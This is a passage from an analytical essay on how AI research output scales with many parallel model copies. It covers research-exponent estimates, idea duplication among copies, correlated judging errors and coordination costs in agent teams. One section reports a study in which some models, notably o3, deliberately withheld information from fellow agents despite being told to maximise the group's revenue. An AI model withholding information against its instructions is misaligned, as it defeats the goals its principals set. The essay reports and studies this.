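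For four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they combined with a deliberately vague starting assumption whose median λ was 1. The resulting medians run from 1.26 for linear programming, a method of optimisation, to 2.14 for programs that solve logic problems. For computer vision, the area closest to modern AI, the median is 1.41 and the 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0. These results are much more informative about the ratio λ/β than about λ, so Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on Stockfish, where the data are best.

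### A constant exponent at the extremes

Readers can also judge a value of λ by what it implies about teams of different sizes. With a constant λ, N researchers achieve as much as a smaller team of M researchers who each work (N/M)^λ times as fast. The table shows how fast the smaller team has to work to match 1,000 researchers.

| λ | Speed needed by 100 researchers | Speed needed by one researcher |
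|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 126 |

Greenblatt finds it reasonable that 100 researchers working 2.5 times as fast could match 1,000, as λ = 0.4 implies. But the same exponent implies that a single researcher of average skill, working 16 times as fast, could match 1,000 researchers and engineers at OpenAI, which Greenblatt considers implausible. At 0.2, the average in the meta-analysis, that researcher would need to work only four times as fast, which is even less plausible.

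Greenblatt puts an exponent of 0.4 at about the 15th percentile as an average over all team sizes from one researcher upwards, but finds it quite plausible for additions to a large staff. These judgements are consistent if, as suggested earlier, the exponent falls as a team grows.

If the exponent λ falls as teams grow, any single value of it is an average over some range of team sizes. A value measured as a laboratory grows from ten people to a hundred would then understate the penalty for a laboratory that grows from thousands of researchers to millions.

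### Slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* considers the reverse question of how much progress a company would lose with fewer and slower researchers. It adds a third company, SlowCorp, to the ordinary company and its automated counterpart.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
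| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier AI company | Similar to a frontier AI company that has expanded rapidly | World's 100 best |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year at 50 times human speed. SlowCorp has enough chips to use the same total compute in its single week. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. They argue that AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, because the step between those two is similar in size. By the same reasoning, someone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster than NormalCorp should expect SlowCorp to be only slightly slower.

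Greenblatt and Lifland allow for a penalty that grows with the number of staff by making SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times larger. With the exponents given earlier, 0.7 up to 4,000 employees and 0.3 beyond, the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is then about as valuable as the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. They describe this allowance as fairly aggressive, and they assumed it rather than estimating it from data.

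If 0.3 continues to hold above 200,000, these two exponents imply that growing from 1,000 researchers to 1,000,000 copies multiplies the company's progress by about 14. Growing to 4,000 multiplies it by 2.6, and the remaining 250-fold increase multiplies it by 5.2. A constant λ of 0.38 would give the same total, so a λ close to 0.4 can describe a thousandfold expansion even if the penalty is fairly mild at the start.

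The conclusion about AutomatedCorp depends less on λ than one might expect. Leaving staff quality aside, NormalCorp's larger staff and longer working time are equivalent to making SlowCorp's employees about 155 times as fast. If that gives ten times the progress, the exponent on labour, adjusted for crowding, is about 0.46, which reflects the limit set by compute, like α in the growth models. With that exponent, AutomatedCorp progresses 10 times as fast as NormalCorp if λ is 0.3, and 21 times as fast if λ is 0.7. Even if its additional 196,000 workers contributed nothing, the 50-fold speed of the rest would make progress 6 times as fast.

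Greenblatt gave a similar answer to a reader who thought the essay underrated how hard it is to divide up research. The reader suggested that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the difficulty of managing them might grow faster than their number, so a speed-up of 10 seemed more likely to him or her than 20. Greenblatt replied that at λ = 0.4, 50 times as many workers increase research speed only fivefold, so most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from the speed of its workers. This argument holds for the thought experiment, but it wouldn't apply to a company whose copies ran at human speed.

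Another reader suggested modelling research as a tree of steps that depend on one another, because the disagreement seemed to be about whether the tree is deep and narrow or wide. Greenblatt doubted that such models would add much beyond the economics literature and evidence of how far AI companies already divide their research. But the estimates in that literature vary too widely to settle which shape is more accurate.

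A more serious objection is to the assumption that adding labour speeds up research about as much as cutting it slows research down. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that today's mix of labour and compute is not special, since the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. One commenter replied that the real limit may be the number of frontier-scale experiments, which, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, has not grown. If so, cutting labour could do much more harm than adding it does good. An automated company could respond by aiming for a smaller model and running many experiments near that size, but the commenter doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2.

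The tenfold slowdown may be a poor guide to the speed-up for two further reasons. A week is barely enough time for people to start a project, so SlowCorp may do worse than its loss of working time suggests. Removing a company's few best researchers may also hurt it more than adding thousands of equally good ones would help. Greenblatt and Lifland concede some of this, but they point out that aliens who thought 50 times as slowly as humans could make the same argument, with a human company in place of AutomatedCorp. The aliens would be wrong to dismiss the speed-up unless they had a specific reason to think that returns to labour ran out at their own speed.

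### From human researchers to AI copies

All of the economic estimates come from human research, where the penalty has several causes that would not affect copies of a model. One is that the average ability of human researchers has declined, whereas all copies of a model are equally able. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. The share of US workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, but because of this decline, the ability devoted to research rose by only about half relative to the labour force.

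*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes from this work that λ should be closer to 1 for AI, which goes further than Ekerdt and Wu do. Their equation for producing ideas has no parallelization penalty, and they use the fall in ability to correct estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their result is good evidence that a simple headcount overstates the growth of human research, but only indirect evidence about λ. It also matters less for estimates based on wage-adjusted spending, which already give less weight to lower-paid researchers.

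Estimates for a whole industry also include duplication between rivals that keep their results secret. The review of Davidson's model cites this duplication as a reason for a larger penalty in AI, where companies and governments compete for a lucrative technology with military uses. Daniel, a commenter, replied that many other industries also have secretive competitors and uninformed investors. The argument doesn't apply to copies within one company, which can all have access to the same results.

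Another commenter suggested that AI systems could share weights and pass on knowledge almost instantly, so many copies would work more like one giant researcher than a crowd of separate people. If so, λ would be higher than for humans. But Greenblatt and Lifland's 50-fold speed already includes some of this advantage, as a gain from better coordination and sharing, so raising λ for the same reason would count that gain twice.

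Another difference points to a larger penalty. Human researchers have different training and habits, which helps them try different approaches, and estimates from human research include that benefit. Copies of one model may lack it. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the automated company has solved this problem, so their speed-up of 20 excludes any loss from a lack of diversity.

The penalty also depends on how large and sudden the expansion is. According to Bloom and colleagues, US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, at an average of 4.3% a year. That was slow enough for new researchers to open new fields and for institutions to adapt. An AI company could increase its number of researchers a thousandfold within months, so the short-run λ would apply, and λ is probably lower at that scale.

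## Duplicated work among copies of one model

Copies of one model lack the variety of a human team because of how a language model produces text. The model uses the text it receives, called its context, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software running it then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Copies with the same weights and the same context compute the same probabilities. If the software always picked the most probable token, all thousand copies would write practically the same proposal, and λ would be 0. Random sampling makes the proposals differ, but the copies still rank ideas alike, so most choose from the same few at the top. They run much the same experiments, and the repeats add little because the company can already use the first result.

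### Counting distinct directions

Some duplication would happen by chance even if the copies had no shared preferences. Suppose a field has m equally good research directions, and each of n copies picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. One copy misses a given direction with probability 1 − 1/m, so all n copies miss it with probability (1 − 1/m)^n. The expected number of directions that at least one copy explores is therefore

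distinct directions = m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^n)

With m = 100 directions, 100 copies explore about 63 of them. On average, 37 directions get one copy, 26 get two or more, and 37 get none. Doubling the copies to 200 raises the number explored to about 87, or 1.37 times as many. If every direction is worth the same, λ is about 0.45 for this doubling.

The exponent λ depends on the number of copies per direction, so it falls as the team grows, even in this very simple model. Going from 10 copies to 20 gives 0.93, because two copies rarely choose the same direction, and going from 200 to 400 gives 0.18, because few directions are left untried.

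Shared preferences make the loss larger. Suppose 80% of the copies choose the same direction and the rest spread evenly over the other 99. Then 100 copies explore only 19 directions, and it takes about 490 copies to explore 63. If instead the list of directions is endless and popularity falls with the square of rank, the top choice attracts 61% of the copies and the next 15%. The number of distinct directions then grows roughly as the square root of the number of copies, so λ is about 0.5 however many copies there are. More generally, if popularity falls as 1/rank^a, with a above 1, the exponent is 1/a. A power law like N^λ can therefore arise from shared preferences alone.

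| Copies | 100 directions, equally popular | 100 directions, one favourite with 80% | Endless list, popularity falls as 1/rank² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 63 | 19 | 13 |
| 200 | 87 | 34 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 87 | 43 |

This waste may not show up in a measured exponent. In the case with one favourite, about 80 of every 100 copies repeat the favourite, but going from 100 copies to 200 still gives a λ of 0.83, which looks like a mild penalty. The exponent is high only because the other 20 in every 100 still have so much left to explore.

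The number of different research directions the copies pursue is a rough guide to progress. Two copies working in the same direction may do different useful work, and the most popular direction may be popular because it is the best, though having 80 copies do the same work on it would still be wasteful.

### How similar the ideas are

Repetition limited early attempts to get more research ideas by running a model for longer. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a model generated repeated batches of ideas on the same topic. The researchers compared the ideas' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled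 off.

In the best-known measurement, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests of all kinds, such as writing a metaphor about time. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of responses scored 0.1 to 0.2.

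Random pairs are a weak comparison because two answers to the same question resemble each other even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that responses expressing different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7 when they answer the same request, and that between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

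Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, while many other images, such as a pickpocket or a glacier, each appeared rarely. This resembles the toy case with one favourite. But people have compared time to a river for thousands of years, and without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell how much of the concentration is specific to language models.

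Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each. They classified every idea by the activity it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which avoids mistaking similar wording for similar ideas. The people produced 208 different combinations of these three features, while the GPT-4o sessions produced 89.

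Most of that gap came from where the sessions started. Within a session, GPT-4o moved into new categories as fast as a person did, at about one per idea. But the first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7 and those of ten sessions with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.2. The comparison between many sessions and many people is the one that matters for parallel copies, and the newer model did worse on it, at least on this task.

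Deng and colleagues argue that this happens because each person knows a small, distinctive part of what humanity knows, whereas a model learns one distribution from everyone's combined writing. Further training on people's ratings then pushes the model towards answers that most raters like. A meta-analysis of five datasets in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also found that models' ideas were less diverse than people's, though it included models as old as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

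The gap in variety between AI and human research ideas depends heavily on how much the copies' contexts differ. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) used five models and five agent designs to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. The average distance between two ideas in the same area was 7.5% smaller than between two human papers. The agents' ideas were more concentrated than the human papers in 11 of 12 fields, with mathematics the exception. The agents started from many different sets of five papers, which probably kept the gap small.

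Different contexts do not remove all repetition, however. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model suggested one research direction to each of 24 AI researchers, based on their profiles. Two pairs of researchers received essentially the same idea, in both cases about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

Evaluations that score one idea at a time miss this duplication. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each look novel compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

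### Making the copies differ

A company can assign research directions so that copies don't choose the same one by chance. In the toy model with equally popular directions, 100 copies assigned different directions explore all 100 instead of 63. Anthropic has given parallel research agents different directions for this reason. But the method needs a list of good directions, and if the same model writes the list, its preferences will shape it.

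A shared log of what others have tried can also help. If 100 copies work first and another 100 then choose only from the untried directions, they cover about 98 directions in total, compared with 87 when all 200 choose without knowing what the others chose. This raises λ for the doubling from 0.45 to 0.62, but the later copies have to wait for the earlier ones to record their attempts.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both remedies. The researchers had agents read the literature up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals, then compared these with the papers people published in 2026. In the field of automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals as there were human papers, and the researchers labelled each proposal and paper with its tasks and methods. The table gives the number of different labels and combinations.

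| Proposals written with | Tasks | Methods | Task–method pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direction | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| A list of the field's most common tasks and methods | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| An assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| An assigned topic and a log of other agents' proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |
| Human papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |

Giving every agent the same overview of the field barely helped, presumably because the agents still shared a context. Assigned topics more than doubled the number of pairs, and the log doubled it again, bringing it above the number in the human papers. The log did not always add this much. For Qwen3.8-27B in machine learning systems, a score of how much each proposal differs from its closest neighbours rose from 32% to 74% with assigned topics and only to 78% with the log, compared with 85% for human papers.

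The wider spread didn't bring the agents much closer to the ideas that human researchers later published. The agents chose the same problems as the human researchers far more often than the same approaches. Expert reviewers who didn't know who had written each text put the chance of success at 47 out of 100 for proposals with no human counterpart, 54 for proposals that matched a human paper, and 71 for the papers themselves. Some of the added variety therefore consists of weaker ideas, and counting distinct directions overstates its value.

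Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, propose a fuller log where agents from different organisations would record their models, settings and intermediate results, and earn rewards for sharing them. They have not yet tested whether it reduces duplication.

Changing the persona takes fewer resources. Deng and colleagues told each session to answer as a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The 99 sessions then produced 208 combinations, the same number as the 99 people. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs produced only 164, perhaps because these entrepreneurs often appear together in the training data.

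A persona also narrowed the ideas within each session. To counter this, the researchers had the model draft ten short titles and revise them to be more distinct before writing the ideas in full. With both changes, 83 sessions produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 from 83 people. The result is encouraging, but inventing fitness products needs far less specialised knowledge than AI research does.

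A general request for originality reduces duplication less. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for unusual metaphors, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Every copy received the same new instruction, so the copies still shared a context.

#### Mixed models and specialised roles

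Using several different models instead of one reduces duplication only modestly. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses extending published papers. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which uses pairwise similarities to estimate how many distinct items a set effectively contains. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. In biology, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

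The 2.9 distinct ideas from ten attempts can't be read directly as a λ of 0.46, because the Vendi score has the problem with similarities that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. Ten hypotheses that were all different would still score only 3.2 if each pair had a similarity of 0.7. The score is more useful for comparing sets of ideas than for counting them, and the comparison suggests that mixing models increases diversity by about a fifth to a quarter. Tang and Yang likewise found that ideas from different models were only slightly further apart than ideas overall, a difference that closed about a third of the gap to human papers.

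The gains can be larger on questions with a definite answer. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. In the paper's analysis, each extra independent line of reasoning removes a share of the remaining uncertainty, and repeating an earlier line removes none. The agents used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may differ less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared errors more often, even if they came from different companies.

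Specialised roles can reduce variety. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal, 50 times for each of 20 topics. Groups of experts from different fields had a Vendi score (a variety measure) of 4.65, while groups of early-career researchers with no leader scored 8.08. The experts' proposals were somewhat better, averaging 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9. When all the agents in a group spoke as equals, those playing senior researchers produced more varied proposals than those playing juniors, so hierarchy seems to matter more than expertise.

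Chen and colleagues also increased the group size from three agents to seven, which raised the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The extra agents joined the same discussion instead of working separately, so they hardly widened the range of proposals.

Trammell thinks the lack of variety among copies is severe today but need not last. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so developers could eventually make a team of copies more varied than a human team by fine-tuning the copies differently or letting them learn from different work. The persona experiment gives this some support for simple ideas, but it is still unknown whether it holds for research skill, where copies would need different knowledge and judgement.

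### When repetition is useful

Some duplication is useful. A training run can succeed by luck, so a second run with a different random seed helps show whether the result is real. A second copy can also find a bug that the first one missed. Oyama and colleagues would reward both the agent that first reported a result and the agent that reproduces it. Planned repetition is better than accidental duplication because a company can direct it at the results that matter most.

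Repeated checks work best when their errors are independent. Suppose one copy misses 20% of the mistakes in a piece of research. If three copies err independently, all three miss only 0.8%. Now suppose each copy still misses 20%, but half of those, 10% of the total, are mistakes that every copy misses because the copies share the same weights. Three copies together then miss 10.1%, and a thousand miss 10%.

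Statisticians express the same loss as an effective number of independent votes. If n judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A group of judges whose errors have correlation ρ is never worth more than 1/ρ independent judges, however large the group. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models judging which of two answers was better were worth only 3.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. At that level, even a million judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. Exact copies share all their weights, so their errors are probably at least as closely correlated.

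Judges from different companies have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models from seven families were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

Voting can even do worse than relying on the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a reliable outside test could have picked out a correct answer to nearly all of them. In AI research, an experiment can sometimes be that test, but it is harder to find one for judging whether a model is safe.

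## Coordination costs and the measured gains of larger agent teams

Even if every copy worked on a different and useful part of a problem, a large team would lose effort to coordination. Some copies have to divide the problem, pass on results, merge the pieces and check that they work together. This lost effort is the second cause of the parallelization penalty, after duplicated ideas. How quickly it grows with team size depends on which copies have to communicate with each other.

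### The number of links

Brooks's law says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, proposed it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). New staff need training from people who are already behind schedule, and each newcomer is another person to keep informed. Among n workers, the number of pairs who might need to talk is

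links = n(n − 1)/2

Ten workers have 45 possible links and 1,000 workers have 499,500, so a hundredfold increase in staff multiplies the links by 11,100.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) expresses links between agents as lost time. Suppose each link takes a fraction c of the time of both agents it connects. In a fully connected team of n agents, each agent then spends c(n − 1) of its time on coordination. If c is 1%, a team of 50 spends 49% of its time coordinating and does as much work as 25.5 agents that don't need to coordinate. Beyond 51 agents, each newcomer takes more time from the others than it contributes, so the team gets less done, and at 101 agents no time is left for work.

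A hierarchy avoids this because agents talk mainly to a manager. A tree of n agents has n − 1 links, so 1,000 agents need 999 links instead of 499,500. Each link takes time from two agents, so the average share of time spent on coordination is 2c(n − 1)/n. This never exceeds 2c, or 2% in the example, however large the team.

A management hierarchy delays messages and loses information. If each manager has up to ten direct reports, 1,000 agents fit into four levels, and a message from one branch to another may take six steps instead of one. A million agents need seven levels and up to 12 steps. Managers also summarise what they pass on. If each step kept 90% of the relevant detail, 53% would remain after six steps and 28% after 12. Although the average number of links per agent is low, managers may have 11 to maintain, while most workers have one.

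### What copies avoid and what remains

Adding a copy of a model to a team avoids much of the work of bringing in a newcomer. The new copy starts with the same skills as the others, so nobody has to train it. A company can also start it from a working copy's context, which gives it everything that copy has read and written so far, along with the same blind spots. In the teams that Zarov and colleagues studied, any agent could open the full record of a teammate's reasoning and actions.

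Reading that record still takes time. Zarov and colleagues calculate working times by assuming that an agent reads 15,000 tokens per second and writes 50. At those speeds, an agent that did nothing but read could keep up with the output of 300 teammates. In a larger team, agents have to rely on summaries, which lose detail just as summaries passed between human managers do.

Dividing the work is no easier for copies than for people. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) studies a common arrangement in which a main agent sends questions to subagents, which search separately and return short reports. The main agent has to wait for the slowest subagent, so if nine need five steps each and the tenth needs 40, the round takes 40 steps. Reports can also repeat one another or mislead the main agent.

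Training can reduce these losses. The researchers judged each report separately, so that a useful one was not penalised when the team failed. Compared with giving every subagent the same credit, this raised accuracy on a web-search benchmark by 2.5 percentage points and shortened the longest chain of steps by about a quarter.

Merging causes the most trouble when agents work on the same material. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini (2026) describes running 16 agents that used a shared task list with locks, so that two agents would not take the same task. Zarov and colleagues recount that Carlini still hit a limit on parallel work when the agents collided on one large bug. OpenAI's documentation similarly recommends subagents for concrete, independent tasks and warns against them when agents must often edit the same material.

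The merged work then needs review. Agents can do some of this, but the people who direct them also have to coordinate with one another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models such teams and predicts that the best number of people falls as their agents improve, because each person has more output to coordinate with everyone else's. The prediction comes only from theory and simulation, but it fits Anthropic's experience that human review became a bottleneck once engineers were merging far more code.

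### Teams of two to nine agents

The most detailed measurements come from Avalon-M1-Mini, a model that Zarov and colleagues trained to work in teams. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All of them have the same weights and share files and a message board.

On long software and trading tasks, coordination took 12% of the team's working time with one specialist (two agents in total) and 30% with eight (nine agents). If each link took the same share of time as in the two-agent team, coordination would take 96% of a nine-agent team's time under the fully connected formula and 21% under the tree formula. The teams were therefore much closer to a hierarchy than to a fully connected network.

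The design included a chief executive, but the model learned during training to add a middle layer of leads. In software-building tasks, lead roles rose from about 1% to 11% of hires. Besides managing, the leads made twice as many productive tool calls as other specialists, and those specialists consulted a lead's record 15 times as often as any other colleague's.

Large teams scored best when they spent 15 to 20% of their time on coordination, and teams that spent much less or much more scored below average.

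#### Working out an exponent

Zarov and colleagues found that lines of code grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. N excludes the chief executive, so this exponent understates λ if the chief executive also contributes. If output were exactly proportional to the total number of agents, fitting it against N would give an exponent of about 0.73 instead of 1. Dividing the measured exponents by 0.73 corrects for the omission, provided the chief executive does as much as a specialist.

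| Type of task | Exponent on specialists | Implied exponent on all agents |
|---|---|---|
| All long tasks | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Fixed answer or specification | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Open-ended | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The gap between the last two rows makes sense, since a team that rebuilds a software library to a fixed specification eventually runs out of code to write. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a team that writes twice as much code may write half of it badly. Studies of human open-source projects show how uncertain such measures are. Zarov and colleagues report that one study found that output grew faster than the number of contributors, while another found that it grew more slowly.

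The time a team needs to reach a given result is closer to what λ is meant to measure. In another test, Zarov and colleagues kept a single agent working until it had written as many tokens as the team with up to eight hires. Over 12 benchmarks, the two reached similar average scores, but the team took about a third of the time. If nine agents are three times as fast as one, λ is 0.5, because 9^0.5 = 3.

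This matches the AI Futures Model's default for coding labour, but that may be a coincidence. The single agent had to continue even if it already had its best answer, which makes the team look faster than it was. But λ would be higher if the teams often hired fewer than eight specialists. The tasks also took minutes or hours, while a research project can take months.

Time spent on coordination explains only part of the loss. If nine agents spend 30% of their time coordinating, they still have the working time of 6.3 agents, yet they finish only three times as fast as one agent. Waiting, duplicated work and pieces that don't fit together could account for the rest.

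#### When more agents make the result worse

Scores on individual benchmarks show how much the benefit depends on the task. The table gives these scores as percentages, and its last column is for the single agent that had to write as many tokens as the largest team.

| Task | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires | One agent, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
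| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 |
| Research and engineering (EdgeBench) | 18.5 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 18.1 | – |

Performance on professional work and research reports kept improving up to eight hires, while performance on software repair was best with two. EdgeBench is the closest of these benchmarks to AI research, since its problems are open-ended and run for up to 12 hours. The best team on EdgeBench scored only 1.4 percentage points higher than a single agent, and the largest team scored slightly lower than a single agent. These differences are small enough that the ranking of team sizes could easily change in another test.

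Most of the improvement in scores came from using more computation. Where teams beat the ordinary single agent, a single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of the gain. Eight agents that worked separately and let another copy choose the best answer scored within a point of the team on average, but took 1.8 times as long. On these tasks, communication between agents saved time more than it improved their answers.

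Two other models, which had no training in this kind of teamwork, scored lower in teams than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, perhaps partly because the tools were unfamiliar. Developers may therefore be able to train models to coordinate, in which case λ could rise even if the tasks stay the same.

#### Stronger models and larger bills

Better models may also gain less from teamwork, because a strong single agent leaves a team less to improve. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five team structures across 260 configurations with the same tools and compute. In Zarov and colleagues' summary, the gain from coordination shrank as the single agent became stronger.

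Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) found similar results when it tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Each model worked alone and as a team in which a lead agent could delegate work to subagents. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, but only Sol at medium effort showed a statistically significant difference in score. An automated laboratory would have to count that extra cost, since it could use the same chips to run more separate projects or let a single agent think for longer.

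Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested a wider range of team sizes, from one to 32 agents. The teams, whose agents all ran Moonshot's Kimi K2, built eight web applications, such as a shop and a library system. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, so the researchers describe eight as roughly the most efficient size.

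That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of efficiency. If a team could divide a fixed job perfectly, eight agents would each use an eighth of the tokens, and the total would stay the same. In the experiment, the total for the same job rose with team size, even below eight agents. Token counts also don't measure how quickly or how well each team finished, so they can't provide a value for λ.

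The researchers also tried a stricter structure, with a central coordinator and fewer direct messages between specialists. It produced work of competitive quality with about as many tokens as other systems, but took longer, as one would expect when messages have to pass through a coordinator.

### What agents share

A team's structure can matter even when its size stays the same. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) used agents to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on AI chips. Every agent worked on the whole problem. The agents worked independently in one version, shared findings in another, and both shared findings and had specialised roles in a third.

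The version with sharing and roles produced the fastest kernels in all seven combinations of task and model that the researchers could compare. Their running times were 1.9 to 27.5% lower than with independent agents, and 1.3 to 33.9% lower than with sharing alone. Sharing alone must have been slower than no sharing in at least one combination, because the gap with independent agents never exceeded 27.5%.

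Zhou and colleagues warn that broad sharing can make agents explore the same ideas, and that a finding shared without the conditions under which it held can mislead other agents. Their system therefore attaches those conditions to each finding. A lead agent may send an unsolved problem to only one other researcher, so that the whole team doesn't pursue the same doubtful explanation, but it can send a supported solution to every agent that might need it.

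#### When agents withhold information

Even a good structure fails if the agents don't pass on what they know. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model start with different pieces of information from a total of 100. Each copy always has two tasks that need four pieces each, and over 20 rounds it can request pieces, send them to others and submit finished tasks. A public directory shows which copy has each piece. The sender keeps its piece, and the instructions tell every copy to maximise the group's revenue.

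With perfect play, the number of finished tasks is roughly proportional to the number of agents, so the rules impose almost no parallelization penalty. Ten agents should finish about 204 tasks. The table shows the percentage of that number achieved by five of the eight tested models. It also shows the results when the software made all the requests and the agents only answered them, and when the software answered all the requests and the agents only asked and submitted.

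| Model | Full game | Agents only answer | Agents only ask and submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

OpenAI's o3 did well when the software answered requests for it, so it could handle asking and submitting. It did badly when its only job was to help others. Yadav and colleagues found deliberate decisions to withhold information in the reasoning that the weak performers wrote before acting. The case is less clear for o3-mini, which did much better in the full game than when it only had to answer requests, perhaps because there were too many automatic requests for it to handle.

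The remedies were fairly simple. Telling agents exactly when to request, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that played poorly, and a small bonus for sharing truthfully helped those that held back. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to newer models. Training can also make agents more helpful. In Avalon-M1, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60% during training.

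### A hundred agents and ten thousand

Results from nine agents are a poor guide to how a million would perform in a laboratory. Zarov and colleagues report that Chen Qian and colleagues (2025) studied more than a thousand agents and found that performance followed a logistic curve. Such a curve levels off, as Amdahl's law also predicts, whereas N^λ keeps growing. The agents had not been trained to work together, so a better-trained team might level off later.

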